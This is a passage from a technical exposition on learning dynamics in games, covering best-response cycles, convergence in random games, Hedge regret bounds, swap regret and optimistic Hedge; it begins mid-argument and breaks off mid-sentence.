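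Best-response dynamics has no regret guarantee, so these good averages are luck. If the three players in Jordan's game start at HTH and all best-respond simultaneously, they switch to THT, then back to HTH, and repeat this cycle forever. Everyone fails in every round, although either fixed action would have succeeded half the time, so the CCE gap is 0.5.

Players can suffer such losses even when they take turns. For example, the game could have a third action, "out", that pays 0.9 whatever the others do, while anyone trying to match or differ from a player who is out gets 0. A player who gets 0 in the six-step cycle can get 1 by switching from heads to tails or from tails to heads, so nobody ever chooses out. Each player averages 0.67, but always playing out would have paid 0.9, so the CCE gap stays at 0.23 however long play continues. The game has a pure Nash equilibrium, in which everyone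 is out, but players who start on heads or tails never reach it.

### Best-response graphs

The best-response graph shows where such cycles can trap play. It is the graph of joint actions behind sink equilibria, except that here an arrow requires the mover to gain strictly. If best replies are unique, the pure Nash equilibria are exactly the points that no arrow leaves. Three properties matter here:

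- A game is **acyclic** if no path of arrows returns to its starting point. All potential games are acyclic.
- A game is **weakly acyclic** if from every joint action some path leads to a pure equilibrium.
- A game is **connected** if it has a pure equilibrium, and every joint action that isn't one has a path to every pure equilibrium.

Acyclic and connected games are both weakly acyclic, but neither property implies the other. The link game is acyclic but not connected. If player 1 is alone on link B, only players on A want to move, so play can't reach an equilibrium with player 1 on A. The matching game with the extra action isn't weakly acyclic, because no best-response move leaves the six-step cycle.

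Best-response dynamics can reach an equilibrium from every starting point only if the game is weakly acyclic. As *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (2011) points out, a game without this property has at least one starting point from which play must go on forever. Weak acyclicity doesn't guarantee that play reaches an equilibrium, though, because some orders of moves can keep play in a cycle that a different order would have left.

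Randomness solves this problem. Best-response dynamics with inertia is the earlier remedy for simultaneous moves, in which each player best-responds only with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats the previous action. H. Peyton Young showed in 2004 that it reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every weakly acyclic game. The argument has three steps:

1. From every joint action, some path of at most L single-player moves leads to a pure equilibrium.
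2. Inertia gives every such path a positive probability, because there is always a chance that the right player moves while the others stay put. In any L rounds, the chance of reaching an equilibrium is therefore at least some q > 0.
3. Players don't leave a pure equilibrium if best replies are unique or if they keep their action in a tie. The chance of still not having reached one after mL rounds is at most (1 − q)ᵐ, which tends to zero as m grows.

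Choosing one player at random each turn works for the same reason. *Decentralized Inertial Best-Response with Voluntary and Limited Communication in Random Communication Networks* (2021) extends the argument to players who only have estimates of the others' actions, provided the estimates become accurate enough to give the right best response.

The proof gives a very weak bound on speed. If one of n players, chosen at random, moves each turn, the guaranteed chance of following a given path of L moves is 1/nᴸ. For ten players and a path of 20 moves, that is 10⁻²⁰.

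### What happens in randomly drawn games

Researchers have studied how common traps are by drawing every payoff independently from a continuous distribution, which rules out ties. If each of the n players has k actions, a given joint action is a best reply for all of them with probability 1/kⁿ. There are kⁿ joint actions, so a game has one pure equilibrium on average. In large games, the number of pure equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution, and about 63% of games (1 − 1/e) have at least one.

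Whether the dynamics finds an equilibrium depends dramatically on who moves when. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, compared a fixed cyclic order with a random one. For more than two players in a fixed order, they proved that the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is at most

6n √(ln q) / √q, where q = kⁿ⁻¹.

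With 30 players and two actions each, this is about 3.5%. But in their simulations with random order, the dynamics reached an equilibrium in almost every game that had one, even with few players and actions.

A fixed order of moves fails because play soon repeats itself. When a player faces the same actions by the others as on an earlier turn, they give the same reply, and the same moves follow. The others' actions can combine in q ways, so, as in the birthday problem, a repeat becomes likely after roughly √q passes through the players. Each newly reached joint action has only about a 1/q chance of being an equilibrium, so play usually repeats before reaching one. With a random order, a different player may move when play returns to the same joint action, and this can lead out of the cycle.

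Connectivity explains why the random order works so well. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* that when there are many more players than actions, all but an exponentially small share of the games that have a pure equilibrium are connected. Best-response dynamics with inertia therefore reaches an equilibrium in nearly all of them. The games used to prove Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem contain cycles in which only one player at a time wants to move, and such cycles are very rare in large random games.

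In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) calculated what share of the games that have a pure equilibrium are not connected. As the number of actions grows, this share tends to about 0.0132 for three players and 0.00002 for four. It tends to zero as the number of players grows, whatever the number of actions.

Tracing arrows backwards from an equilibrium explains these numbers. For each player, k − 1 joint actions lead to the equilibrium by that player's move, so there are n groups of k − 1. In each of these joint actions, each of the other n − 1 players is playing a best reply with probability 1/k, and whenever one is, another group of k − 1 joint actions leads to that joint action. On average, therefore, about n − 1 further groups lead to each group.

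With three players the average is two, and the chain behind one group dies out with probability 0.203. All three chains die out with probability 0.203³ ≈ 0.0084, which leaves an equilibrium that few joint actions can reach. Dividing by 0.63, the probability that a game has an equilibrium, gives a probability of about 0.013 among games that have one. With two players the average is one and such a chain is certain to die out, so almost no large two-player games are connected.

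Heinrich and colleagues found that in two-player games with k actions each, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is about √(π/k), or 18% for k = 100. Choosing players in random order doesn't help when there are only two, because choosing the same player twice in a row only slows play down. Play also reaches a cycle or an equilibrium quickly. The chance that it hasn't reached either by turn x√(2k) is about exp(−x²/2), so for k = 100 there is an 86% chance that it reaches one within 28 turns.

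Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) study the number and length of these two-player cycles in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*. If we count a pure equilibrium as the shortest cycle, a game with independent payoffs has only about (ln k)/2 cycles, or roughly seven for a million actions. The longest cycle typically has length of order √k.

In random common-interest games where each player has k actions, the only best-response cycles are pure equilibria, and there are about k/2 of them. In random zero-sum games, longer cycles are about as common as with independent payoffs, but pure equilibria are very rare. Their expected number is (k!)²/(2k − 1)!, which is about 0.0001 for ten actions.

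Ties between payoffs increase the number of pure equilibria. *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) studies games in which each of n players has two actions, and the two actions give a player the same payoff with probability α. At a given joint action, each player has no better action with probability (1 + α)/2, so about (1 + α)ⁿ of the 2ⁿ joint actions are pure equilibria. For 100 players whose payoffs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, that is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

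Ties also remove arrows from the graph, which creates more traps. Collevecchio and colleagues still proved that for any α strictly between 0 and 1, best responses in random order very probably reach an equilibrium before any trap when n is large. The theorem also covers a walk that ignores payoffs and changes a random player's action at each step until it reaches an equilibrium. The result therefore reflects how few traps there are compared with equilibria, and isn't evidence that best responses are good at finding equilibria.

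These theorems are also about games with no structure. Johnston and colleagues showed that acyclic games, which include all potential games, make up at most a fraction exp(−cn2ⁿ) of the random n-player games with a pure equilibrium, for some constant c > 0. Acyclic games are rare because fixing all but two players' actions leaves a two-player game that contains a cycle with probability at least 1/8, and a large game contains a huge number of these two-player games. Routing games and auctions have far more structure, so a result for nearly all random games might not hold for them.

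### Arriving eventually can take exponentially long

Best-response dynamics can reach an equilibrium with probability 1 and still take longer than anyone could wait. A simple count shows that this is usually the case in random games. Heinrich and colleagues proved that when players take turns in a fixed order, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium within t turns is at most t/kⁿ⁻¹.

Essentially the same limit holds when players move in a random order. When play first reaches a joint action, the player who just moved is playing a best response. Each of the other n − 1 players is doing so with probability at most 1/k. Earlier turns can't have raised this probability, because if one of these players had already responded to the others' current actions with their own current action, play would have reached this joint action then. A new joint action is therefore an equilibrium with probability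 at most 1/kⁿ⁻¹, and each turn reaches at most one new joint action.

With 30 players and two actions each, kⁿ⁻¹ is about 537 million. Best-response dynamics reach an equilibrium within a million turns in at most about 0.2% of games, and they need at least 268 million turns to reach one in half of all games. The connectivity theorem still applies to these games, but only far beyond the first million turns.

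Heinrich and colleagues also simulated playing orders that repeat after p turns. With longer random sequences, play was more likely to reach an equilibrium, but the successful runs took longer on average. This trade-off is probably partly a selection effect, because under a short repeating order, play succeeds only if it reaches an equilibrium before it starts to cycle.

As mentioned earlier, no cleverer uncoupled rule can avoid exponential times in every game. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, proved this by counting the bits that players must exchange. Their proof for pure equilibria builds a game from a known hard problem:

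1. Two people each hold a secret set of joint actions and want to know whether the sets overlap. In the worst case, this takes as many bits as there are joint actions, which is 2ⁿ with two actions each.
2. Split the n players into two teams, one for each secret set. If the joint action is in a team's set, all its members get their highest payoff.
3. Otherwise, two members of that team play matching pennies with each other, so one of them always wants to switch.
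4. A pure equilibrium is then exactly a joint action that belongs to both sets. Any procedure that finds one, or establishes that there is none, has solved the original problem.

With two actions each, the players reveal at most n bits per round through their choices, so they need at least on the order of 2ⁿ/n rounds. Games where every sequence of improving moves ends are not much easier. With four actions per player, Hart and Mansour's bound for them is still of order 2^(n/2) bits. This is consistent with the n/ε bound for potential games, which requires an exact potential and gives only an approximate equilibrium.

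Approximate Nash equilibria are also hard to reach in general games. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that with two actions per player, there is a fixed ε for which any such procedure needs 2^Ω(n) rounds in the worst case, even if players can randomise. Correlated equilibria are much easier to reach. Hart and Mansour show that players can reach one by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in n.

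### Games close to a potential game

Some games of conflicting interests are nearly potential games. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, define the distance δ between two games as the largest difference between what a player would gain from a switch in one game and from the same switch in the other. Adding a constant to a player's payoffs doesn't change these gains, so it doesn't affect the distance.

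If a game is within δ of a potential game, best responses in random order eventually stay among joint actions whose Nash gap is at most δkⁿ. Suppose play keeps returning to a joint action where some player gains g by moving. That move must be part of a cycle of at most kⁿ moves. In the potential game, the gains around any cycle add up to zero. In the actual game, each gain differs by at most δ, so the gains add up to at most δkⁿ. Since none of them is negative, g is at most δkⁿ.

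For ten players with two actions each, guaranteeing a Nash gap of 0.01 would require δ below 0.00001, so this guarantee is usually too weak to be useful. The guarantee is stronger if the trap is known to be small. If play stays within six joint actions, for example, the gap is at most 6δ.

The guarantee can also be much weaker than necessary. In the link game, any switch changes the mover's cost by at least 1, so changing the game by any δ below 1, in the original cost units, leaves every best response and all fifteen pure equilibria unchanged.

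Jordan's game is as far from a potential game as payoffs between 0 and 1 allow. The six gains around its cycle add up to 6, whereas in a potential game they would add up to 0, so δ is at least 1. It can't be more than 1, because a game with constant payoffs is a potential game and is at distance 1 from Jordan's game.

Far from potential games, tiny changes can have large effects. Candogan and colleagues give this two-player example, with the row player's payoff first:

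| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row B | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

For a small positive θ, best-response dynamics end at (B, B). If we replace θ with −θ, the row player prefers to leave (B, B), and play cycles through all four outcomes forever. However small θ is, one of the column player's moves in each cycle gains that player 2. Both versions are at a distance of about 1 from the nearest potential game, so the theorem guarantees very little for either.

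For two players with two actions each, this distance is the absolute value of the sum of the four gains around the square, divided by four. For larger games, Candogan and colleagues find the nearest potential game by convex optimisation. The optimisation needs a variable for each joint action, so it is practical only when the full payoff table is small enough to write down.

### Detecting a cycle and what to change

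If players take turns in a fixed order and break ties by a fixed rule, play will cycle forever once a joint action recurs at the same point in the order, provided that some player has changed action in between. A program can detect this while storing only one joint action. It saves the joint action after passes 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and compares the joint action after each later pass with the saved copy.

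When players move in a random order, a return to an earlier joint action proves only that the game has no potential, not even an ordinal one. Play may still leave the cycle and reach a pure equilibrium. To prove that it can't, one has to list every joint action that best responses can reach from there and check that none is a pure equilibrium. This is easy for the six-step cycle but may be infeasible in a large game.

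The sum of the movers' gains shows earlier that the game has no exact potential. In an n-player exact potential game with payoffs between 0 and 1, this sum is at most n, because the potential varies by at most n. In Jordan's three-player game, every move in the cycle gains 1, so the sum exceeds 3 on the fourth move.

The remedy depends on the cause:

- **A fixed order or simultaneous moves.** Choose the mover at random, or add inertia. With at least three players, this is often enough.
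- **Two players with many actions.** Let the mover pick any improving action at random. Johnston and colleagues cite a proof by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that this finds a pure equilibrium in nearly all large random two-player games that have one.
- **A trap under best responses.** Accepting any improving action can help here too. In the matching game with the extra action, a failing player may then choose out, and the others can follow until everyone is out. According to *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (2024), weakly acyclic games are the largest class in which this looser rule, with inertia, is guaranteed to work. Beyond them, one can restart from a different joint action or let discontented players try actions that don't immediately improve their payoff.
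- **No pure equilibrium.** No change to the order or the choice of improving moves can help, and this is the situation in about 37% of large random games. If the CCE gap of average play is small or negative, as in Jordan's game with turn-taking, average play is still a usable result. Otherwise the players need a procedure that keeps regret low, such as Hedge.

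## Hedge when players' interests conflict

Unlike best-response dynamics, Hedge with a suitable step size guarantees that a player's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the payoffs are. This bound holds however the players' interests are related, so if all players use Hedge this way, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria (CCEs) in every finite game.

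### The regret bound

Suppose one player has k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. Let Wₜ be the player's total weight after t rounds, the sum of exp(η Vₜ(a)) over all actions a, so W₀ = k. We compare W_T both with what the player earned and with what the best fixed action would have earned.

1. Round t multiplies the weight of each action a by exp(η vₜ(a)). Since pₜ(a) is that action's share of the total weight, Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁ = Σ pₜ(a) exp(η vₜ(a)).
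2. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that ln E[exp(ηX)] ≤ η E[X] + η²/8 for any random X between 0 and 1. If X is the payoff of an action drawn from pₜ, this gives ln Wₜ − ln Wₜ₋₁ ≤ η vₜ(pₜ) + η²/8.
3. Adding up all T rounds gives ln W_T ≤ ln k + η · [v₁(p₁) + … + v_T(p_T)] + η²T/8.
4. The total weight is at least the weight of the best fixed action b, so ln W_T ≥ η V_T(b).
5. Combining steps 3 and 4 and dividing by η gives

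Regret ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the price of starting with no opinion and learning slowly, and the second is the price of reacting too strongly to single rounds. The two are equal at η = √(8 ln k / T), where the bound is smallest:

Regret ≤ √(T ln k / 2).

Hartline gives a looser version, 2√(T ln k), which would require eight times as many rounds for the same accuracy.

### From regret to a coarse correlated equilibrium

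As explained earlier, the CCE gap of average play is the largest regret of any player divided by T. With the best step size, it is therefore at most √(ln k / (2T)), and average play is an ε-CCE after

T = ln k / (2ε²) rounds.

For ε = 0.01, this is about 23,000 rounds with 100 actions per player and 69,000 with a million. Halving ε quadruples the number of rounds. The number of rounds doesn't depend on the number of players, so 23,000 are enough for two players or two thousand, although each round may take far more computation with two thousand.

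If the players draw actions at random and we record only the actions drawn, sampling adds at most √(ln(n/δ) / (2T)) to the gap with probability 1 − δ. The bound then depends on the number of players n, but only through its logarithm.

Feedback has a much larger effect on the number of rounds needed. For players who see only the payoff of the action they took, Hartline cites a bound by Peter Auer and colleagues of 2.63 √(k ln k / T) on expected regret per round. With 100 actions and ε = 0.01, this comes to about 32 million rounds, compared with 23,000 for players who see the payoff of every action.

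### Step sizes when the number of rounds is unknown

The best step size depends on T, but a user with a target CCE gap ε doesn't need to choose T. Substituting T = ln k / (2ε²) into the formula for η gives η = 4ε, whatever the number of actions. For a target of 0.01, one can run Hedge with η = 0.04, compute the CCE gap during play, and stop once the gap is below that target. The bound above limits how long this can take.

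With a constant step size, though, the guarantee never gets better than η/8. At η = 1, that is 0.125 however many rounds the players add. For a gap that keeps shrinking, there are two standard methods:

- **Restarting.** Run Hedge in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds, each from scratch with the best η for its length. The regret bound grows by a factor of at most 3.42, so the same accuracy takes up to 12 times as many rounds.
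- **Shrinking steps.** In round t, compute the probabilities from the running totals with ηₜ = 2√(ln k / t). The regret after T rounds is at most (ln k)/η_T + (η₁ + … + η_T)/8, which is at most √(T ln k). This only doubles the number of rounds.

*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* analyses a version of Hedge that multiplies each round's payoffs by that round's step size and never rescales them later. The guarantee applies to a weighted average of play, in which each round's weight is proportional to its step size. The weighted regret vanishes if the sum of the squared step sizes becomes negligible compared with the sum of the step sizes. With steps proportional to 1/√t, the gap shrinks like (ln T)/√T, slightly slower than before.

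### What the players do from round to round

The bound applies to average play and barely restricts the strategies in any particular round. *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (2024) calls the resulting prediction "rather mild" for this reason and because CCEs can include irrational play.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. One player gets 1 if two coins match, and the other gets 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 1/2. Hedge players who start anywhere else spiral away from this point. With η = 0.1 and a start close to the equilibrium, each turn of the spiral takes about 126 rounds and is 17% wider than the last.

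James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2018 that this outward drift occurs in every zero-sum game with an equilibrium x* that uses every action. They measured distance from the equilibrium by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of x*(a) ln(x*(a)/p(a)) over a player's actions. This divergence is zero at the equilibrium and grows without limit as the probability of any action goes to zero.

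One update changes a player's divergence by ln Z minus η times what x* would have earned in that round, where Z is the normalising sum in Hedge's update. By Jensen's inequality, ln Z is at least η times what the player actually earned. The two players' combined earnings equal what their equilibrium strategies would have earned in total, because the game is zero-sum and players are indifferent between their actions against an equilibrium strategy that uses every action. The total divergence therefore never falls, and it rises unless both players are indifferent between their actions in that round.

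*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) uses the same divergence to show that players who draw their actions at random still drift towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* shows that, under noise, Hedge and related methods can converge only to pure Nash equilibria. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so they can't converge in that game.

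Average strategies are still useful in two-player zero-sum games. If the CCE gap is ε, the two players' average strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, by the earlier argument about best gains for exact CCEs. Kroer (2024) notes in *AI, Games, and Markets* that such iterative methods are the practical choice for large games such as poker, where linear programs become too big.

Outside zero-sum games, even the averages can keep moving. In a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, two players each choose a number from 1 to 3. A player gets 2 for choosing the number after the opponent's (1 comes after 3), 1 for choosing the number before it, and 0 for choosing the same one. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose uniformly at random, which earns each player 1 on average.

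According to *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (2023), Daskalakis and colleagues showed in 2010 that the average strategies of two Hedge players do not converge in Shapley's game. Play cycles through six joint actions, each of which gives one player 2 and the other 1. The inertia that slowed Hedge in the spiral game also makes play stay at each joint action longer than at the one before, eventually about 2.55 times as long under fictitious play. At that rate, the players have spent about 61% of all rounds so far on a joint action by the time they leave it, so the averages never settle.

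This is consistent with the CCE guarantee, because average play gets ever closer to the set of CCEs even though it keeps moving around within it. Each player's average payoff swings between about 1.28 and 1.72, always above the Nash equilibrium payoff of 1.

*Approximating Nash Equilibria in General-Sum Games via Meta-Learning* (2025) tested regret-minimising algorithms on variants of Shapley's game with one perturbed payoff. None of the standard algorithms reliably found the Nash equilibrium, and several typically ended at a correlated distribution.

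In Jordan's three-player matching game from the previous section, Hedge players also move away from the mixed equilibrium. With η = 0.1, small deviations typically grow by about 2.6% per round, or a hundredfold in 180 rounds. Play then approaches the same six-step cycle that best responses follow, but each stage lasts longer than the one before, by a factor of 1.618 (the golden ratio) under fictitious play. Each player's average success rate swings between 0.5 and 0.81, whereas under best-response dynamics with turn-taking it stays at 2/3. The CCE gap tends to 0 with Hedge and to −1/6 with best-response dynamics, so in this game best-response dynamics does slightly better by the measure normally used to judge Hedge.

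Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues studied a version of the game in which one success earns more than the others. According to *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021), they proved that the continuous-time limit of Hedge converges to the cycle when that reward is above 7, from all mixed starting points except those where all three players use the same strategy.

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, found general conditions under which such cycles attract play in the continuous-time versions of fictitious play and Hedge. A cycle of joint actions is stable under one if and only if it is stable under the other, and a polynomial-time test on the payoffs decides whether it is. A cycle is always stable, whatever the sizes of the gains, if at every joint action on it, the only move that doesn't lower the mover's payoff is the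 one to the next joint action. The cycles in Shapley's and Jordan's games are of this kind.

### Plain Hedge cannot beat the 1/√T rate

The order √T in the regret bound is the best possible against an opponent who chooses payoffs to hurt the player. Players who all use Hedge face more predictable opponents, so one might hope for a faster rate. Chen and Peng (2020), in *Hedging in games*, proved that plain Hedge doesn't achieve one. For every large T and every constant step size, they found a two-player game with two actions each in which some player has regret of order √T at some point between rounds T and T + √T. Their proof uses a different game for each range of step sizes:

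- **Small steps, of order 1/√T or less.** One player's second action is always worse, and Hedge takes at least on the order of √T rounds to abandon it.
- **Large steps, of 3 or more.** Both players want to choose different actions but start with the same strategy, so they overshoot together, as in the congestion games discussed earlier.
- **Steps in between.** In matching pennies, the outward drift brings one player so close to a pure strategy that it hardly changes for the next √T rounds or so. During much of this time, one player loses steadily. Either player could have broken even with a fixed action, so these losses become regret.

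A small change to the update, covered in the next section, gives faster rates.

### What Hedge does beyond the guarantee

As shown earlier, a CCE can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. Hedge doesn't end up there. Suppose action a always pays at least δ less than some fixed mixture of the player's other actions. After T rounds, the mixture's running total is ahead by at least δT, so the probability of a is at most

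exp(−ηδT).

In the earlier example with inferior copies A⁻ and B⁻, the difference is 0.1. With η = 0.04 and four actions, the bound for ε = 0.01 requires about 6,900 rounds. By then, Hedge plays each inferior copy with probability below one in a trillion.

This calculation assumes that players see exact payoffs. *Hedging under uncertainty* (Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos, 2017) proved that dominated actions also die out with probability 1 when players see noisy payoffs, however large the variance of the noise. If the step size doesn't shrink too fast, these actions die out at a nearly exponential rate, much faster than the 1/√T rate in the regret bound.

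Eliminating one layer of dominated actions is easy, but doing so may make other actions dominated, and eliminating many layers can take exponentially long. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2021) shows this with a game in which two players choose numbers from 1 to k. Player 1 gets the number they chose if it is at most one above player 2's, and player 2 gets theirs if it is no higher than player 1's. A player who exceeds their limit loses c. Choosing 1 is dominated for player 1, then for player 2, then choosing 2 is dominated for player 1, and so on until both choose k, which is best for both.

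For c ≥ 3k² and step sizes that never increase, they prove that with probability at least 1/4, one player gives the action k essentially no probability until round 3^(k−2). With 20 actions, that is about round 387 million. The cause is again inertia, because each number looks good for a long time before it becomes dominated. The theorem relies on a severe penalty. With 20 actions, c is at least 1,200, so one step up the ladder is worth less than 0.001 on a scale where the penalty is 1. But in simulations, Wu and colleagues also found very slow convergence with much smaller penalties.

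Their remedy is to have each player multiply all running totals by (t/(t + 1))^β before adding the payoffs of a new round, so that old rounds gradually lose influence. With a suitable β, this removes all layers in polynomially many rounds, even if players see only noisy payoffs for their own actions.

Hedge can also converge to pure equilibria when players' interests conflict. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by switching alone. In *Exponentially fast convergence to (strict) equilibrium via hedging*, Cohen, Héliou and Mertikopoulos (2016) proved that Hedge players who start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it. With a constant step size η, their distance from it after t rounds is at most a constant times exp(−aηt), where a is roughly the smallest loss any player would suffer by switching. With exact payoffs, larger steps only make convergence faster.

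With noisy payoffs, one unlucky round could permanently push the players out of the region from which play converges to the equilibrium. Cohen and colleagues therefore use shrinking steps proportional to 1/t^β, with β between 1/2 and 1. If the initial steps are small enough, play converges with any desired probability below 1, and its distance from the equilibrium shrinks like exp(−c t^(1−β)) for some constant c.

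In the matching game with an extra action "out", worth 0.9, best-response dynamics that start on heads or tails never find the equilibrium in which everyone plays "out". Hedge players who start with equal probabilities immediately see that heads and tails each have an average payoff of 1/3, and with η = 0.1 each plays "out" with probability 0.99 after about 70 rounds. Even if they started with very little probability on "out", they couldn't cycle forever at a CCE gap of 0.23, because the regret bound eventually forces the gap down to about η/8 = 0.0125.

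### Getting a correlated equilibrium instead

If every player's swap regret over T rounds is at most εT, their average play is an ε-correlated equilibrium. Players who want to reach a correlated equilibrium therefore need an algorithm that keeps swap regret low.

Low swap regret also protects against manipulation. Hartline reports that an opponent who knows a player uses an ordinary low-regret algorithm can sometimes earn more than they would by publicly committing to the best fixed strategy. In the long run, an opponent can't do this against a player with low swap regret.

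In 2007, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. Each player runs one copy of Hedge for each action, and copy i searches for the best replacement for action i.

1. In round t, each copy i recommends a mixed strategy qᵢ.
2. The player finds a mixed strategy p such that p(a) = p(1) q₁(a) + … + p(k) q_k(a) for every action a, and plays it.
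3. After seeing the payoff vector vₜ, the player passes p(i) · vₜ to copy i, which updates as usual.

Suppose there are two actions, copy 1 outputs (0.7, 0.3), and copy 2 outputs (0.6, 0.4). The player then plays (2/3, 1/3), because 2/3 · 0.7 + 1/3 · 0.6 = 2/3.

Step 2 ensures that the player chooses each action with the same probability whether it draws action i from p and plays it, or draws copy i from p and plays what that copy recommends. The copies' total earnings therefore equal the player's. On the share of play given to action i, copy i has low regret compared with any fixed replacement for that action. Adding up these regrets over the k copies gives low swap regret.

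If all copies use the same η, the earlier proof gives each of them a first term of (ln k)/η. The second terms add up to at most ηT/8, because the shares p(i) add up to 1 in each round. The total is at most k(ln k)/η + ηT/8, or √(kT ln k / 2) at the best step size. An ε-correlated equilibrium therefore takes

T = k ln k / (2ε²) rounds,

exactly k times as many as an ε-CCE. For ε = 0.01, this is 2.3 million rounds with 100 actions and 69 billion with a million. Each round is also more expensive. The player has to update k² weights and solve a system of k equations, so the total work for a fixed ε grows at least like k³.

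### Faster in k, slower in ε

For 16 years, nobody knew whether achieving low swap regret required at least k rounds. In 2023, two teams independently found that it doesn't if ε is fixed. The algorithm in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) needs (ln k / ε²)^O(1/ε) rounds, and *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) gives a nearly identical algorithm and bound.

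TreeSwap, a method by Dagan and colleagues, runs low-regret algorithms at d different speeds. If Hedge needs M rounds to reach a regret of ε per round, TreeSwap runs for M^d rounds. The slowest level changes its strategy only M times, each time using the average payoffs since its last change. In each of the M blocks between these changes, the next level starts a fresh copy of Hedge that changes its strategy M times, and so on down to a level that changes every round. In each round, the player plays an equal mixture of the d levels' current strategies.

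The proof compares neighbouring levels. If a level keeps its strategy fixed during a block, swaps could increase its reward in that block by at most the gap between the best fixed action's reward and its own. The next level restarts in that block and gets nearly as much reward as that best action, so the slower level's possible gain is at most the difference between the two levels' rewards, plus ε. Averaged over all levels, these differences cancel except at the two ends, which leaves a swap regret per round of at most ε + 1/d.

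TreeSwap's work per round is of order k on average instead of at least k². But because of the exponent d, high accuracy takes far too many rounds. With a million actions and a tolerance of 0.5, TreeSwap with three levels needs about 15 million rounds, compared with 28 million for Blum and Mansour's method, but a tolerance of 0.5 is of little practical use on a 0-to-1 scale. With a tolerance of 0.1, the best number of levels is 12, and TreeSwap needs more than 10⁵² rounds, compared with 690 million for Blum and Mansour's method. TreeSwap is an improvement when ε is much larger than ln ln k / ln k, which in practice means games where players have astronomically many actions.

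No other algorithm can avoid this trade-off entirely. Dagan and colleagues prove that any method needs either nearly k/ε² rounds or a number exponential in a power of 1/ε, even if the opponent fixes all payoffs in advance. The fast rates also require that players can submit mixed strategies. If only the drawn actions count, the number of rounds Blum and Mansour need is already close to optimal. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) still gives essentially the same two round counts for games with listed actions.

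Some useful equilibrium concepts lie between CCE and correlated equilibrium. In *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) showed that ordinary gradient descent protects players against many deviations that depend on their current strategy, as well as against fixed actions. They extended this result to mirror descent, the family that includes Hedge with a constant step size, for a corresponding set of deviations. Average play under Hedge therefore satisfies somewhat more than the CCE conditions without any change to the algorithm, though in general it is still not a correlated equilibrium.

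## Speeding up Hedge by predicting the next round

Hedge reacts to payoffs only after they arrive. When all players use it with small steps, however, each player's payoffs change little between rounds, so the latest payoffs are a good forecast of the next ones. Optimistic Hedge uses this forecast by counting the latest payoffs twice:

pₜ₊₁(a) is proportional to exp(η · [Vₜ(a) + vₜ(a)]).

Equivalently, the player multiplies pₜ(a) by exp(η · [2vₜ(a) − vₜ₋₁(a)]) and renormalises, with v₀ = 0. The player adds the latest payoff, adds it again as a forecast of the next round, and subtracts the previous forecast. Each player only has to store one more payoff vector than in ordinary Hedge.

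In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, Orabona (2026) traces the idea to Popov's 1980 method for finding saddle points. Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan brought it to online learning in 2013.

Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, with η = 0.1, play under plain Hedge spirals outward, and each turn is 17% wider than the last. The forecast in optimistic Hedge makes each turn 15% narrower instead, so play converges to the equilibrium.

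### How prediction lowers regret

The second term of plain Hedge's regret bound, ηT/8, allows for payoffs that vary as much as possible across a player's actions in every round. Optimistic Hedge pays only for the part of this variation that the forecast missed. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, use the following inequality, which holds for η up to 1/8:

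Regret ≤ (ln k)/η + (2η/3) · Σ Varₜ(vₜ − vₜ₋₁) − (η/3) · Σ Varₜ(vₜ₋₁).

The sums run over the T rounds, and Varₜ is the variance across actions when the player draws an action from pₜ.

- The first term is the price of learning slowly, as for plain Hedge.
- The second term charges the player for forecast errors. It is small if payoffs change little from round to round.
- The third term is a credit. It grows whenever the player is still mixing between actions whose payoffs differ.

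If the sum in the second term is at most half the sum in the third, plus some constant B, then regret is at most (ln k)/η + 2ηB/3, no matter how long play continues. Research since 2015 has largely focused on proving that payoffs change slowly enough to meet this condition.

### From T^(1/4) to a constant

In *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015) proved the first regret bound better than √T for games with any number of players. They used an older inequality that bounds each player's regret. Each round adds η times the square of the largest payoff change to this bound and subtracts dₜ²/(4η), where dₜ is the sum of the absolute changes in the player's own probabilities.

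We can get their rate from the charge alone. In one round, optimistic Hedge shifts at most 0.75η of a player's probability between actions. With n − 1 opponents, no payoff can therefore change by more than 0.75(n − 1)η, and apart from a small term for the first round,

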